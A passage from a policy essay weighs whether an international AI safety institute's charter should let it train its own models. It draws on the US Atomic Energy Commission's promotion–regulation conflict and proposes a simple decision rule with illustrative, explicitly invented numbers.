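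4. The Institute shall not train a model on classified information unless the government that supplied it agrees that every member's vetted staff may examine the model.

Paragraph 2 lets each member veto individuals, as states can veto IAEA inspectors. A member could abuse this power to exclude a whole nationality, though a right of appeal to an independent panel would make that harder. Paragraph 3 matters most for access but is the least likely to survive negotiation, because the United States would have to give up the control it used in June. If the US stays outside the institute, the paragraph will have no effect on access to American models.

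Under paragraph 4, the institute's model may be less useful for research on weapons or cyberattacks because it would lack classified data. But the institute could sell a share of the model to new members without asking one government's permission. If the members decide they need the classified data, they could train a separate model on it and leave the first one free of restrictions, though they would have to pay for two training runs.

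## Whether a charter should leave development open

The founders can leave development open, so that the governing body may approve a large training run by an ordinary vote, or rule it out, so that the members would have to amend the charter first. A charter that rules it out needs no rules on who may examine the institute's own frontier model. The choice matters mainly for near-frontier research models and models for public use (levels 4 and 5), since few governments or companies would object to small experimental models.

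### Arguments for leaving it open

AI changes faster than governments negotiate. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University says a new generation of frontier models arrives every one to two years. CERN's members took more than three years to accept a revised convention that nearly all of them wanted. At that pace, an AI institute could get permission to train a model two generations after it needed that permission.

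However, amending the charter to permit development may take less time than getting the chips. Belfield points out that companies will already have ordered the leading chips by the time governments agree on a project, so a public project would have to commit to buying the next generation. If an institute has to wait two years for chips anyway, its members can amend the charter in the meantime. This won't work if a single government can block the amendment, or if most governments never get round to accepting it, as happened at the IAEA.

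Some safety research may also need models that the institute trains itself, because developers who publish a model's weights seldom publish all its training data or the intermediate versions that might show when it learned to deceive. The Chatham House essay on a CERN for AI adds that researchers may not want to work for a public body whose systems lag behind the most capable ones.

The same essay also gives reasons for doubt. The best safety research may happen alongside the companies' own work, and a separate institute could draw researchers away from it. Studying a model's internal computations may not require the latest model. These points weaken the case for training a near-frontier model, but an institute would still need to train experimental ones. A researcher who wants to know how deception develops has to train a model repeatedly under different conditions, and no company is likely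 to retrain its best model for an outsider. Smaller models are enough for this work until someone finds a dangerous behaviour that appears only in large ones.

A working institute also has staff, premises and voting rules that its members accept, which a new body would take years to acquire. Chatham House says it is arguably harder to start an international body today than it was just after the Second World War. But the seven European states behind the new Paris laboratory launched one without converting an existing institute. After ten years of testing, an institute will have hired mostly testers, and companies will have signed agreements with it on the assumption that it doesn't compete with them. Belfield proposes starting development with a purpose-built pilot project and paying for each larger computing cluster only if the previous one went well. If governments can start with a pilot,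 they have less need to convert a testing institute.

### Arguments for ruling it out

Companies have less reason to show unreleased models to an institute that could become a competitor. Even an ordinary tester can worry them, because some evaluations may require a copy of the model, and Chatham House says that providing one could undermine a company's commercial interests. The worry would be greater if the tester's governing body could later vote to train a rival model.

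But AISI had no programme to build frontier models when it lost access to new American ones in September 2026, reportedly at the White House's request, so a ban on development would have made no difference. A ban may reassure a company that is free to cooperate, but it cannot replace the consent of that company's government. Belfield would address companies' fears by making the companies partners in the public project, with a share of the profits. This could work for a developer, but a tester should not profit from the companies it examines.

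Rival countries may expect the institute to move into AI development later. Belfield argues that a country that expects to lose a race for advanced AI can accept the winner's dominance, negotiate, or threaten to retaliate, for example with cyberattacks or a blockade. If a group of American allies founded an institute whose charter allowed it to train frontier models, China might start preparing its response before the institute bought any chips.

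Belfield thinks a joint project would alarm a rival less than a national one, because a government would find it hard to persuade all its allies and partner companies to join a surprise attack. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run was starting and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of this information to the rival. Goldstein and Salib (2025) go further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, arguing that the two countries should back one laboratory together. Belfield considers this neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage. His argument for a joint project is a good one for a government choosing between a joint project and a national one, but it is less useful to the founders of a safety institute, because an institute that can only test models is less threatening than either.

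Finally, governments that want only research may refuse to join an institute whose charter allows development. Frazier (2024) argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that AI is still so new that an international research body offers the best chance of finding its risks and benefits. A government that agrees with him may not want its money to go into a commercial product. If development were an optional programme, that government could stay out of it and still take part in the research.

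A ban on development could also deter other members. A commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations says that most middle powers currently have little interest in governing AI and care more about innovation. It cites Japan's AI law and India's light regulation, and concludes that cooperation is more likely to work if it begins with development.

A ban probably wouldn't bring in the United States either. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He was objecting to control, and a body that only tests American companies' models looks more like control than one that builds its own. In the same debate, President Macron called for the capacity to audit AI models and said that France would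 take part in the race to develop them, so one government may want both.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Another argument for a ban is that an institute that builds AI systems will judge them too kindly. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power for twenty years, is a good test of this argument.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology. In 1954 it let private companies into the field and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, encouraging a civilian nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000), who was the historian of the agency that later took over the regulation, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

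The conflict appeared within two years. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor, called a fast breeder, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking.

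The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. In August it granted a construction permit by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before operating the plant. One commissioner who voted for the permit admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily have issued one at that stage, but said waiting might delay a very important programme.

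The conflict later affected research too. By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors far larger than any in operation. If one lost its cooling water and an emergency system did not cool the fuel in time, the fuel might melt through the building meant to contain it. Engineers had little evidence that the emergency system would work. The AEC nevertheless moved money from safety research on these reactors to the development of fast breeders, despite complaints from its advisers and regulatory staff.

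In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, so the result was far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work. Walker explains that the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor at the time, and that electricity companies wanted the agency to license plants faster.

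According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The NRC took over regulation 100 days later, and a separate administration took over research and development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

The AEC's record is good evidence that a conflict of interest can distort decisions about safety even when officials take safety seriously. In Walker's account, the AEC did not neglect safety, but its officials considered promoting nuclear power more urgent than regulating it, though no more important. Safety was largely a matter of judgement, and officials found it easier to assume that science would answer the open questions than that companies would build reactors without encouragement.

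AI testing also leaves a lot to judgement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote AISI's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. An institute that had spent years on its own model could in good faith give it the benefit of the doubt.

In other respects the AEC is a weaker precedent. Its conflict of interest came mostly from a duty to promote a private industry. An institute that trained one research model and never released it would have no industry to promote, although its budget and reputation would depend partly on the model. The AEC could also license reactors, whereas AISI cannot approve or block a model, so a biased AISI report would do less damage than a biased licensing decision.

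The AEC's faults also had other causes. Members of the congressional committee threatened to make it build nuclear plants itself if companies were too slow, and a separate regulator might have come under similar pressure. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 per cent. Conflict of interest was also just one of the motives for splitting up the AEC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations listed consolidating energy research first among the bill's purposes, which also included better regulation. The split did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor.

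Congress had considered a split much earlier. After the dispute over the breeder, committee staff advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. An AI institute faces a similar difficulty, since some of the best testers are engineers who also want to build AI systems. In 1957 Congress chose a milder remedy, giving the safety advisers a basis in law and requiring the AEC to publish their reports and hold public hearings on every reactor application. The later secrecy about the cooling tests suggests these measures were not enough, perhaps because they covered licence applications and not the AEC's own research.

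*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they agreed about the risks of the bomb after Hiroshima. This is a serious objection to copying nuclear treaties, but it matters less for an institute's charter, because an organisation can favour its own project whatever the technology.

### Who would build the models instead

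Founders who rule out development at a safety institute may still want governments to build AI somewhere else. Belfield suggests four institutions:

1. National rules for the largest training runs.
2. An International AI Agency, which would set standards and check compliance.
3. An agreement to sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that meet those standards.
4. A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies, which would train frontier models.

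The agency could inspect the partnership and the organisations in each country that received copies of its models. This would avoid most of the AEC's problem. But Belfield also wants the agency to promote AI research and spread its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy, and promotion compromised the AEC. His partnership might also disappoint governments that want a share of control, because he expects the United States to make the decisions and only inform or consult the others.

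The European Council on Foreign Relations commentary proposes a club of middle powers that would start with development and might eventually extend to governance. The motive is clear, since the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and all other countries together released 13. The danger is that the members would have spent billions on a model of their own by the time the club wrote rules for judging AI models.

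Researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, have explored a laboratory that several countries would run together. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and takes ideas for its governance from the high-containment laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses. An earlier CIGI paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues), proposed a similar laboratory to develop models whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level. Under that proposal, nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

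Several advocates of treaties against dangerous AI want something similar, according to the review by Scholefield and colleagues. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, with a limit of 10²¹ FLOP that the parties would review every year. In another paper they propose that a single multinational body develop all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training runs above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4.

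These advocates do not object to a public developer as long as it is the only one. If a safety institute trained frontier models while companies carried on as before, the world would have one more developer. In their view, a charter should allow the institute to develop AI only when a treaty bars everyone else from doing so.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development they considered too risky. An institute with that power should not also build frontier models, because it would have to decide whether to stop its own training run and could delay a competitor's.

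### A rule for deciding

The founders can combine these arguments in a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the members will later want the institute to develop AI, and G the gain from having the authority ready if they do. Let S be the cooperation the institute loses now, from companies and governments, because its charter leaves development open. The founders should leave it open if

p × G > S

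Only G is multiplied by p, because the institute loses the cooperation whether or not it ever expands.

Suppose p is 0.2 and G is 50, measured in the same unit as S. The expected gain is then 10, so the founders should leave development open if S is 5 and rule it out if S is 15. With S at 15, they would need a p above 0.3 or a G above 75 to justify leaving it open. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely, but there is some evidence on each.

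The value of p may be fairly low even though many people want a new public or joint AI developer, because none of their plans relies on converting a safety institute. Besides ECFR's club and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint, Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory with public and private partners, named after the European aircraft maker. If one of these plans succeeds, governments will have less reason to expand the institute.

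G depends on how long the members would otherwise wait for authority. It is small if they can amend the charter in nine months, as the EU did with EuroHPC's regulation, and large if an amendment could take decades. G also depends on what else the institute lacks. Belfield projects that a frontier training run could cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster about ten times as much. An institute without that money would gain little from the legal authority. An institute that wanted to train a mid-sized research model might lack only the authority.

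G can also be negative, because the members may be wrong to want development. Suppose the authority is worth 100 in four cases out of five, but in the fifth the institute trains a model that does harm of 150. G is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150, or 50. If the harm is 400, G falls to zero, and no value of p can justify a loss of cooperation. People who expect a catastrophe from more powerful AI would put G far below zero.

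Founders can investigate S more directly by showing companies and governments two draft charters, one that bans AI development and one that leaves it open, and asking which they would accept. Companies may exaggerate their objections to the open charter, since a ban would protect them from a competitor. Founders also can't check the answers against a close precedent, because no AI safety institute has yet become a frontier developer. If ECFR is right about the middle powers, S could be negative, meaning that an open charter would attract more members than it put off.

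The founders can apply the rule to each level of activity separately. Small experimental models compete with nobody, so S is close to zero and even a modest gain justifies allowing them. For frontier models meant for public use, S is probably at its highest, and legal authority is a small part of what the institute would need. Near-frontier research models are the hardest case. The argument for allowing them would be much stronger if researchers found dangerous behaviours they could not reproduce in smaller models and companies refused to let them study the large ones.

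### How far others can trust a ban

A promise not to develop AI is only as firm as the rule for amending it. If two-thirds of the members can lift the ban, a company that shares its models with the institute today has to consider whether two-thirds may want to lift it in five years. Making the ban harder to amend makes the promise more credible, but it also makes it harder for members to change course when they have a good reason.

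Suppose G = 50 and S = 15 describe a choice between an open charter and a ban that nobody can lift. If the members have a chance q of lifting the ban in time, they gain less from an open charter, because they might get the authority anyway. G becomes 50 × (1 − q). If companies and other governments discount the ban by the same proportion, S becomes 15 × (1 − q). With p still at 0.2, the results are:

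| Chance of lifting the ban in time (q) | p × G | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 |

On these assumptions the ban is always the better choice, but its advantage shrinks from 5 to 0.5 as the ban becomes easier to lift. Real companies may not discount a ban so evenly. If they think a ban is worthless whenever two-thirds of the members can lift it, the founders gain no cooperation by including one, and the members still have to amend the charter if they later want to train a model.

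Even an entrenched ban on development binds only the institute. Its member governments could found a separate developer and hire the institute's testers, who would bring what they had learned about companies' models. A company could protect itself better through its access agreement. The agreement could let the company withdraw its models, and require the institute to delete the company's confidential files, if the institute or a new body founded by the same governments started training models above an agreed size. It could also bar testers who had seen those files from working for the new developer for two years.

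The members can amend their charter without a company's consent, but not the company's contract with the institute. The contract should require arbitration of disputes, since the institute would probably be immune from suit in national courts. The members could still choose development, but they would know beforehand which models they stood to lose access to.
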